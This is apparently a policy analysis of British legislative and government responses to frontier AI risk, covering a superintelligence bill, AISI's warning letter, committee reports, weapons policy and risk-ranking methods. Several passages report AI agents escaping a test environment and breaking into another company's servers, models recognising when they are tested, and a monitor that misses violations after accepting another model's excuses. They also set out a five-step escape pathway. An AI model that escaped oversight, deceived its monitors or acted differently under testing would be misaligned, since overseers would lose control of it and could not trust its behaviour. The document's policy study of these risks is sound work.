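Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He told peers that every country had signed it within two years, but only about two dozen signed at first, and it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. The protocol has still been a great success, partly because manufacturers found substitutes that did the same job. Narrow AI could partly substitute for superintelligence. AlphaFold already helps medical researchers and can do little else, but no narrow system would satisfy a government that wanted to dominate its rivals. Cheating on the protocol is also easier to detect. When factories in eastern China went back to making a banned gas in the 2010s, scientists measured it in the air, whereas a secret training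 run leaves no such trace.

Parallel Parliament records that on 26 January Harding asked for a commission on superintelligence, citing as a precedent the committee on embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. The committee recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory, at a time when scientists could do so for only a couple of days. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and it has lasted.

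Warnock's example is good evidence that a country can agree on a limit before the technology reaches it. But a 14-day limit is easy to define, while experts still disagree about what would count as superintelligence. Viscount Camrose, who spoke for the Conservatives, told peers that regulation would lag behind AI until countries shared a definition even of AGI. Embryo researchers also needed a British licence to work in Britain, and they weren't competing with foreign armies. Camrose said on 26 January that rules on developing superintelligence would have to be global because the research can happen almost anywhere. A commission could settle Britain's position, but it could not make other countries agree.

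### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, has proposed a ban in a private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in September asking him to back it, according to Stan. They are about one in twenty of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses.

The bill follows a long campaign by ControlAI, and more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign by January, according to Clement-Jones. The smaller number in September doesn't necessarily mean that support fell, because backing a campaign commits a member to less than backing a particular bill. Clement-Jones listed four of the campaign's proposals, each of which would be difficult to write into law: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before release, and licences for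 advanced AI.

A ban on deliberate development depends on what a company intends. OpenAI's lawyers could call its planned automated AI researcher only a research tool, while the company's critics could call it the last step before superintelligence. Parliament could instead ban training runs above a certain size, which would be easier to check, but a fixed limit would miss smaller runs as methods improved.

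Dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones, as Moonshot found when it tried to limit its model's hacking skills. Testers can measure a capability only once a model has it, and some models now show signs of detecting when they are being tested.

Requiring companies to prove their products are safe before release would catch many faulty ones. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the model involved. To cover such cases, the rule would have to apply before a company used a powerful model internally.

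Licensing is the most practical of the four. An official could visit the data centre, see who has access to the model and check that the monitoring is switched on, which it wasn't at OpenAI. The government could also attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the emergency shutdown mechanisms Goldsmith suggested for data centres. But a British licence would cover only work done in Britain and companies that wanted to sell there.

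Sobel's bill is very unlikely to become law while the government opposes it. Private members' bills get little debating time, and opponents can use it up by talking. Ten minute rule bills, one common kind, have little chance of progress without unanimous consent or government support (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Private members' bills were already competing for time in October (Hansard Society, *Parliament Matters Bulletin*, 2026). Lord Holmes's earlier bill to create an AI authority passed the Lords in 2024 but lapsed when the Prime Minister called an election.

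Private members' bills have changed the country when ministers wanted them to. The Abortion Act of 1967 began as one and passed because the government gave it extra time. Sobel's bill can be useful even if it does not pass, because its supporters have to say exactly what they would ban, and Burnham has a specific proposal to answer when he says that people must stay in control of AI.

### Other legislatures

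Several speakers said that Britain was falling behind other places, but the laws they praised mostly regulate AI without banning superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and Viscount Colville asked ministers on 3 February to consider a similar duty. The US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2025 that developers be required to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. California's legislature had gone further in 2024 by passing a bill that required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, told the Westminster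 Hall debate that intense lobbying had defeated the bill and that Britain should expect the same.

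## What have ministers and parliamentary committees concluded?

Ministers now accept that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Two parliamentary committees want a law to govern the companies that build frontier models, but ministers have not proposed one. Britain's policy on AI in weapons also consists of ministerial promises rather than law.

### Growth first

In late 2025 the government described superintelligence as a subject of "considerable debate and uncertainty" and talked about AI mainly as a source of growth. In a December debate on AI safety, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, opened his reply to MPs with plans for new "AI growth zones" and more computing power for British researchers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 ministers were still telling peers that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Narayan later told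 a committee that people too often see a trade-off between innovation and safety, and that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it (UK Parliament transcript).

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July and made the AI minister's post more senior before he changed AI policy. On 20 July he appointed Narayan Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with the right to attend Cabinet, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Narayan had previously been Minister for AI Opportunities.

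After the attack on Hugging Face, MPs pressed Narayan about the rules. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to him on 4 September to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, also wrote to him that month. Narayan (2026) replied that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any.

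On 1 October the AI minister complained that Parliament was too gloomy about AI. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Eleven days later he announced a set of new defences, so he evidently objected more to the gloom than to the idea that AI was dangerous.

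The most concrete of these was an extension of a programme that uses frontier AI to find flaws in the government's software. In two pilots, it had helped 18 departments find and address 1,352 flaws in 548 code repositories. Narayan also told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when an AI agent causes serious harm, and that ministers might strengthen a cyber security bill already before the Lords. They were considering, for example, how organisations could report near misses. He said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to judge the risks of their own products.

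In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them without inspectors. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The comparison is a good one, but it helps his critics, because the inspectors of 1833 had a law to enforce and the right to enter a mill, while AISI tests the models that companies agree to show it.

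Narayan also told his audience that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Nobody has built a superintelligence, so his claim went beyond the evidence and beyond many of the warnings he had complained about.

### AISI's letter

On 29 November, AISI's directors gave the government its starkest official warning so far in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, potentially causing significant harm.

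Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes their statement that they knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self also quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of recursive self-improvement, might appear only once it was already under way.

The letter included figures on how quickly AI research is changing. The company figures in the table below come from a German blog's summary, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), and the hacking figures come from Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

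| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' work that an average OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | Half an eight-hour day, early 2026 | Almost six eight-hour days |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI, with people supervising | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26% |
| Time for the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete to double | Eight months | Under five months by February 2026, and less since |

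OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own figures, which measure activity rather than progress. Agents finish slightly under half of OpenAI's multi-hour research tasks without help, so six days of their work may include several days that a researcher has to throw away. Anthropic's figure depends on what counts as leading a project. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in less than a year is too large to dismiss as a quirk of measurement.

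AISI's figures on oversight are more troubling. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Monitoring software had flagged around 100,000 records of their work, and people had read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. If 100 of the flagged records described something serious and reviewers picked 50 at random, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers presumably start with the records that the software ranks as worst, so their chance of finding the serious ones depends heavily on how well it ranks them.

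There is reason to doubt that it would. When AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%, perhaps because it accepted that model's excuses, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5. GPT-6.2 Astra also identified 85% of runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them.

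The AI Security Institute (AISI) accompanied the letter with its *Technical primer* for non-specialists, which is more measured than much of the press coverage. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and AISI sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up.

One news report left out some of the caution. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed to AISI the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published, those are Burnham's own words, spoken between two quotations from the letter. He had just read out the letter's sentence saying it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

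AISI's point about late evidence is a good argument for preparing before anyone is sure. It could also justify almost any measure, because a lack of evidence would never count against it. Ministers can avoid this problem by asking companies for the evidence they already have, much of which is secret.

### Burnham's four principles

Burnham gave several reasons for what he called a change in posture when he appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He had received the letter and had talked to other leaders and to the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He said that even people in the industry were worried about the pace and thought governments should intervene. He added that the number of AI-assisted cyber attacks had jumped in November.

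These reasons support different conclusions. The attacks are evidence that criminals are misusing existing AI, and they would be just as serious if AI progress stopped. They don't support the claim that AI is about to build its own successors, for which Burnham relied on AISI and the companies.

He proposed four principles for an international agreement:

1. People keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong, and can step in.
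2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, check how developers manage the risks.
4. Developers build AI for good purposes and keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would follow the principles. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from talking to the companies. That suggests the companies like the wording, but they may still refuse to hand over redacted evidence.

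Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, after a meeting in Miami. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI will publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting and that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. It also says the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and cyber defence.

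The G20 leaders meet under Britain's presidency in November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world can't wait that long. If the trend METR reported continued until then, the length of software task that AI can complete would grow from 27 hours to around 270. The G20 also can't enforce what its members agree, so the compact would need national laws or inspections to back it up.

Burnham could pass such laws in Britain first, but he called for international agreement and announced no AI bill. He also did not adopt the ban on superintelligence that his government had rejected in September. His view of the danger is now much closer to that of the backbenchers who want a ban, though he has moved only part of the way towards their policy.

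### Two committees, two sets of harms

In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the government was too focused on AI safety and should do more to seize the opportunities (Research Live, *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords*, 2024). It thought that "apocalyptic concerns" were exaggerated and that cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation mattered more (IT Pro, *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*). The committee was right that cyber attacks would come first, but its view that the more distant danger was exaggerated is harder to defend now that AISI shares some of the concern.

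The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reported on 14 September 2026 after ten evidence sessions. It concentrated on discrimination, privacy and remedies for people who have been harmed. Its examples included sexual deepfakes, face recognition in public places, and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

Another of its examples, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, shows why redress is difficult. The worker may not know that AI was involved. The employer may not be able to explain the result, because nobody can see why the system produced it. The software's developer may have passed liability to the employer by contract. Because no single body is in charge of AI, the worker may not know where to complain.

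The Joint Committee on Human Rights therefore wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The regulator would cover the whole supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's 20 recommendations include duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, and a ban on AI that tries to infer people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

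Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up frontier AI instead. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of the committee's own. The table sets each gap beside the closest principle.

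| Gap the committee found | Closest of Burnham's principles |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | None |
| No legal right of access to models | Independent checks |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Independent checks |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Control |
| No evidence of safety required before release | Independent checks |
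| No duty to report incidents | Transparency |
| No power to restrict or stop a model | Control |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Keeping AI from people who would misuse it |
| Weak liability and redress | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None |

A principle doesn't give anyone the legal power to act on it, even where it addresses a gap in the law. If AISI tested a model and concluded that it was too dangerous to release, but the company disagreed, somebody should be able to step in under Burnham's first principle. At present, AISI could give its opinion but couldn't stop the release, because it isn't a regulator. The committee wants the government to have that power, though, like a British licence, it would cover only work done in Britain and models that companies wanted to sell there.

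Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Burnham's party, which makes its call for legislation harder for him to dismiss. Its proposals differ from the human rights committee's more in subject than in principle. A worker wrongly accused by crude software would get no help from a power to stop a frontier model, and a ban on emotion inference wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Byrne's committee acknowledged that no single approach would be enough, and recommended both a digital rights framework and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

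### Mollick and Yampolskiy

In December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American professors, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, who disagreed about where Parliament should direct its attention. Mollick studies how AI affects work and education, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody should build a superintelligence. Sir Desmond Swayne asked how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and Mollick said four or five, according to the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

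Mollick and Yampolskiy both said that big technology companies couldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Mollick argued that even well-meaning companies can't foresee what a general-purpose technology will do. He said the people behind ChatGPT had no idea it would disrupt education. Yampolskiy thought the situation was worse, because no company had explained how it would control a superintelligence even if it wanted to.

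Mollick wanted officials to watch for harms as they appeared and respond quickly with new rules. He thought trying to anticipate every bad effect could make matters worse. Yampolskiy wanted governments to treat advanced AI like chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with international bans and monitoring, and to encourage narrow systems for particular problems instead. When Swayne asked about stocking up and building a bunker, Yampolskiy replied that bunkers don't help against superintelligence.

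Mollick's approach suits harms that people can see and survive, such as a chatbot that damages someone's mental health. It would fail if the first serious mistake left no chance to correct it, which is what Yampolskiy fears. Yampolskiy's proposed test for dangerous research would also flag chatbots that millions of people already use. He suggested that inspectors could recognise such research by the variety of its training data, since a general system needs data of nearly every kind, but ordinary chatbots need the same variety. He conceded that his measures would at best delay the problem.

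Mollick said he could not measure the risk of a destructive superintelligence, and he did not claim to have refuted Yampolskiy. He asked the committee not to let "the five discourage you from listening to the 11s", and he wanted Parliament to deal with changes to jobs and schools that were coming anyway. The committee's report followed his priorities more closely than Yampolskiy's. By the time it appeared, though, AI agents had broken into real companies, and the subject it had left to others looked more urgent.

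### Human control of weapons

Parliamentary committees have given the Ministry of Defence conflicting advice on AI. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Lisvane published *Proceed with Caution*, on AI in weapons. It concluded that the government had not kept its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. The committee wanted human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, a bigger role for Parliament, and Britain to lead efforts towards an international ban on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

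The sharpest disagreement was over whether Britain should define autonomous weapons. The ministry argued that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The committee thought it could write one that would last. The government still declined to adopt a definition in its February 2024 reply, maintaining that existing humanitarian law was the right basis for regulating these weapons. It also repeated its earlier promise of human political control over nuclear weapons.

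The ministry also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. Because it refuses to define the term, nobody outside the ministry can test that statement. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once a sailor has switched it to automatic. Many definitions would cover the Phalanx, so the ministry evidently uses a narrower one that it hasn't published.

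The Commons Defence Committee made nearly the opposite complaint, that the armed forces were adopting AI too slowly. *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (January 2025) found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it was doing, and called for better data, computing and skills. The two committees' demands are partly compatible, because an army with poor data can't use AI quickly or safely. But ministers have committed more money to speed. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, costing more than £1 billion, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

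The government's policy on human control dates from June 2022, when the ministry said it opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. "Context-appropriate" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer sets limits on where and when a weapon may attack and then lets it choose its targets. JSP 936, a directive issued in November 2024, requires military teams to assess the ethical risks of their AI and to make particular people accountable for it.

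That is more useful than a slogan, but ministers could withdraw either document without asking Parliament. The policy is also clearest about weapons that act alone, while the targeting web is a network that helps people decide, like the American system behind the strikes on Iran. A British officer could keep full formal control of every strike and still have only a minute to check each one. Neither the Lords committee's missing definition nor the 2022 policy would specify how long a check should take.

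### What has become law

Most of what ministers and committees have announced or recommended since 2023 is not yet law, as the table shows.

| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without consent, including with AI | Law, under an act passed in 2025 |
| Tougher cyber security rules for essential services | Government bill still before Parliament |
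| AISI's tests of frontier models before release | Voluntary |
| Incident reports by AI developers | Burnham's principle and a committee's recommendation |
| Power to stop a frontier model | Committee's recommendation |
| AI bill and new regulator | Committee's recommendation |
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Backbencher's bill, without government support |
| Human involvement in the use of weapons | Ministry policy |
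| Manchester Compact | British aim for 2027 |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest of these to becoming law. It would bring data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers under the rules that already apply to services such as energy and water. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules.

The bill mainly places duties on the organisations that are attacked. A hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its network, but the agent's developer would not have to report that the agent had escaped, unless ministers add the duties Narayan said he was considering. The Prime Minister's Office has promised an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should be covered. Until ministers act on that review, the new rules would not apply to the Department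 for Work and Pensions, where an attack forced services offline the week before Burnham gave evidence.

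## How should policymakers separate speculative risks from near-term ones?

No government has the time or money to act on every warning about AI at once. The simplest way to set priorities, dealing first with harms that have already happened, works for most problems but fails for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### Putting observed harms first

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts AI risks into two levels. Level 1 covers risks that people can observe now, namely job losses, biased output and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Level 2 covers misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, which he describes as unobserved and almost impossible to work on. He wants governments to concentrate on Level 1 because he thinks attention to Level 2 produces rules for a system that doesn't exist and helps large AI companies present themselves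 as the only people who can keep it safe.

The method requires anyone who wants public money to point to a harm that has occurred, which protects ministers from whichever campaign tells the most frightening story. But the two levels are less distinct than they look. El Louadi's evidence on jobs is a forecast that more than 300 million are "at risk". Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

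One of his arguments about the second level is also flawed. He cites shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, as a sign of diminishing returns from research. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they had to shrink as scores approached the maximum of 100%.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without runaway self-improvement should make people more sceptical of it. That record justifies only slightly more scepticism, because for nearly all of that time no computer could have done AI research. In 1944 no nuclear weapon had ever destroyed a city, but that was poor evidence about whether one would in 1945. Human extinction could never appear on a list of observed harms, because nobody would be left to record it, so ranking risks by observed harm puts the worst outcome last however strong the other evidence is.

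Risks can also change levels quickly. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed AI systems were not yet capable of undermining human control. By July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's servers. People could still stop the agents, but a minister who had classed the whole subject as speculative in January would have been badly prepared.

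AI is advancing faster than laws can be made. If the length of software task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, in the three years a law might take to pass and come into force.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

El Louadi's ranking depends partly on the idea that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how much different risks worried them.

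Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. They remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the claim that one fear simply replaces the other.

The survey experiment with headlines is weaker evidence about governments. A respondent can worry about two things at once, but a minister who spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. The experiment also can't test whether companies use talk of extinction to steer lawmakers away from rules on privacy or competition.

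Public spending is a better guide to what governments neglect. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for protection against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber defence schemes and an extra £120 million for AISI, which works on both present and future dangers. Most of this money would be useful even if nobody built a superintelligence. The same announcement includes £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. Someone who thinks unemployment is the main danger could fairly call that too little, but the gap is due more to spending on cyber and biological defence than to spending on superintelligence.

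Disputes about near-term harms can be harder to settle with evidence than disputes about speculative ones. Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions mattered more in podcast guests' arguments about AI companions than in their arguments about extinction. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for example, doubted that a relationship with a machine was the kind of good that ought to count, though he did not dispute figures showing that AI companions reduce loneliness. More data won't resolve that disagreement, so a government that regulates AI companions will have to make a moral judgement.

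### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may mean imposing rules that turn out to be useless or harmful. But if governments wait for strong evidence, harm from AI may arrive first, or spread too fast for anyone to stop it.

Passing a bad law is easier to correct than failing to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. Parliament can repeal the law, though companies and officials who have built their work around it may resist. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall it. This favours acting early against irreversible harms and waiting where people can repair the damage.

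Governments can also fund better evidence. A trial that compares beginners who use AI in a laboratory with beginners who don't costs much less than a ban on biological AI models, and its result could show whether such a ban is worth considering.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. The decisive kind is what people usually imagine, a single event in which a superintelligence seizes control. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyber attacks, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society over years, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

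If she is right, some work on near-term harms also reduces existential risk. A government that can keep its hospitals running during cyber attacks and its elections trustworthy would be better able to survive a larger crisis. Her argument is less useful for choosing between near-term harms, because almost any social problem could contribute to an accumulating catastrophe. Societies have also recovered from world wars and famines, so a list of near-term harms is not enough to show that they would add up to permanent ruin.

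*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a different approach. It compares risks on seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and then traces the steps by which a hazard leads to harm. The same technique can show which parts of a speculative risk are already near-term. A simple pathway for a rogue AI agent might have five steps:

1. The agent gets out of the environment its operators set up.
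2. It breaks into other organisations' systems.
3. It keeps running somewhere its operators can't shut it down.
4. It gains enough money, computing power or human help to survive a serious attempt to stop it.
5. People can't regain control.

Agents took the first two steps in the summer of 2026, but no publicly known agent has completed the other three outside a test. Only those last three steps are therefore speculative, and better monitoring would help with the first two however likely the later ones are. The list doesn't show how likely an agent is to get from one step to the next, and a catastrophe could also follow a different route.

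### The National Risk Register

Britain has an official method for comparing very different dangers. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies the country might face. The government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how it works.

Officials begin by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because attackers' methods change faster. For an attack, they weigh what the attackers intend, what they can do and how vulnerable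 their targets are.

Finally, they score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including damage to essential services and security. The table gives the bands that the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) uses for likelihood, deaths and economic cost.

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
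| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A new pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which makes it one of the most serious risks on the list.

The method suits attacks that use AI. Officials can describe a cyber attack on the water supply, estimate how many homes would lose water, and raise its likelihood score if AI makes attackers more capable. They have revised such scores before, moving cyber attacks on infrastructure from a "minor" risk in the 2020 edition to a "moderate" one in the 2023 edition, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. The 2026 edition added attacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems. Some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's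 *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The 2026 guide does not list AI itself among the most significant risks. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. A separate assessment, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 such risks, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. Officials don't score them the way they score risks in the guide, because they think probabilities are less useful for slow changes that affect everything else.

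That is reasonable for AI's gradual effect on jobs, but an AI agent that disabled several hospitals overnight would be an emergency like any other. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, didn't promise that it would, but replied that the science department's separate AI risk register already included them, according to UK Parliament records.

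Climate change raises a similar difficulty. An MP asked Jarvis about tipping points, where slow warming could cause sudden, lasting change. His answer, *Climate Change* (2025), explained that the Register covers emergencies likely in the next two to five years, and that officials consider how longer-term trends might make those emergencies worse. Both assessments could still miss a danger that builds slowly and then strikes suddenly.

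The Register's time periods would also make these risks harder to compare. An AI agent that escaped by accident would presumably count as a non-malicious risk and be assessed over five years, even though its abilities might change as fast as any attacker's. Comparing it with a deliberate attack, which is assessed over two years, would require adjusting the numbers. A 10% chance over five years is about the same yearly risk as a 4% chance over two, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 3.

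Extinction fits the scale even worse. AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which comes to about 0.19% over five years if the risk is spread evenly. Extinction would therefore score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same impact score as a disaster that killed 1,001 people. The scale suits the Register's purpose, which is to help emergency services and councils prepare. But no council can prepare for extinction, so governments need a different method to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

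The Register could still include several versions of an AI emergency that people would survive. Before 2023, its worst case for a pandemic was a disease like influenza, and Covid-19 showed the danger of planning around one scenario. For AI, one version could begin with criminals and another with an agent that nobody had told to attack. The second is worth planning for because, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than governments are used to.

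### A break-even sum

A government can decide whether a preventive measure is worth its cost without knowing the exact probability of the disaster. Suppose the measure costs *C*, the disaster would cause a loss *L*, and the measure would remove a fraction *f* of the risk. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the measure is worth *p* × *f* × *L* on average. It therefore pays for itself if

*p* > *C* ÷ (*f* × *L*)

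The extra £120 million for AISI is one example. Suppose the disaster would kill all 69 million people in Britain. Officials assessing road safety schemes value each death prevented at roughly £2 million, so the loss would be £138 trillion. The table shows how likely the disaster would have to be for the £120 million to pay for itself.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
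| 1% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 8.7% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 87% |
| 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | Never pays |

The formula multiplies the probability of disaster by the share of the risk the measure would remove, so the two matter equally. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' estimate. Both groups should still support the measure if it would remove 0.1% of the risk, and oppose it if it would remove only 0.001%. They would disagree only if the true figure were between about 0.003% and 0.023%. Public debate concentrates on the probability of disaster, but asking what the money would achieve may often be more useful.

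Nobody has measured what share of the risk AISI removes, but people can state their assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AISI would find a fatal problem that everyone else had missed, a 10% chance that somebody would act on the finding, and a 10% chance that acting would be enough. Multiplied together, these mean AISI would remove 0.1% of the risk. If the government had a legal power to stop a dangerous model, the second figure might rise to 50%, which would make the same testing five times as valuable. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, more money for testing could be worth much less than the power to act on the results.

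A measure can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. For example, a British ban might do so if it sent researchers to a country with weaker rules. The ban would then be unjustified, however likely disaster was.

The same calculation works for near-term risks. The Treasury is spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure. If the centre cut the risk of an attack that did £10 billion of damage by a tenth, it would pay for itself if such an attack was otherwise more than 7% likely. Officials could later check their estimate of that likelihood against real attacks, which they can't do for estimates of extinction risk.

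Breaking even is a low standard, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. A minister should compare AISI with other ways to spend £120 million, including other ways to reduce the same danger.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Many people distrust weighing a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability, because a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however unlikely he thinks the mugger is to keep the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

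A campaigner can do the same by counting future generations in the loss. If extinction would prevent ten thousand trillion future lives, a measure with almost no chance of working would still pass the test and rank above every hospital and school in the budget.

Another objection is that people can't estimate such small chances. Nobody can tell whether a measure removes a millionth of the risk, removes a billionth, or adds a millionth by making rivals race, so policymakers can only guess whether it reduces the risk at all.

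Governments could ignore every risk whose probability is below some limit, such as one in a million, but a risk can fall below any such limit if someone divides it finely enough. A factory with a 1 in 2 million chance of exploding each day would be below the limit every day, although its chance of exploding within ten years would be about 1 in 550.

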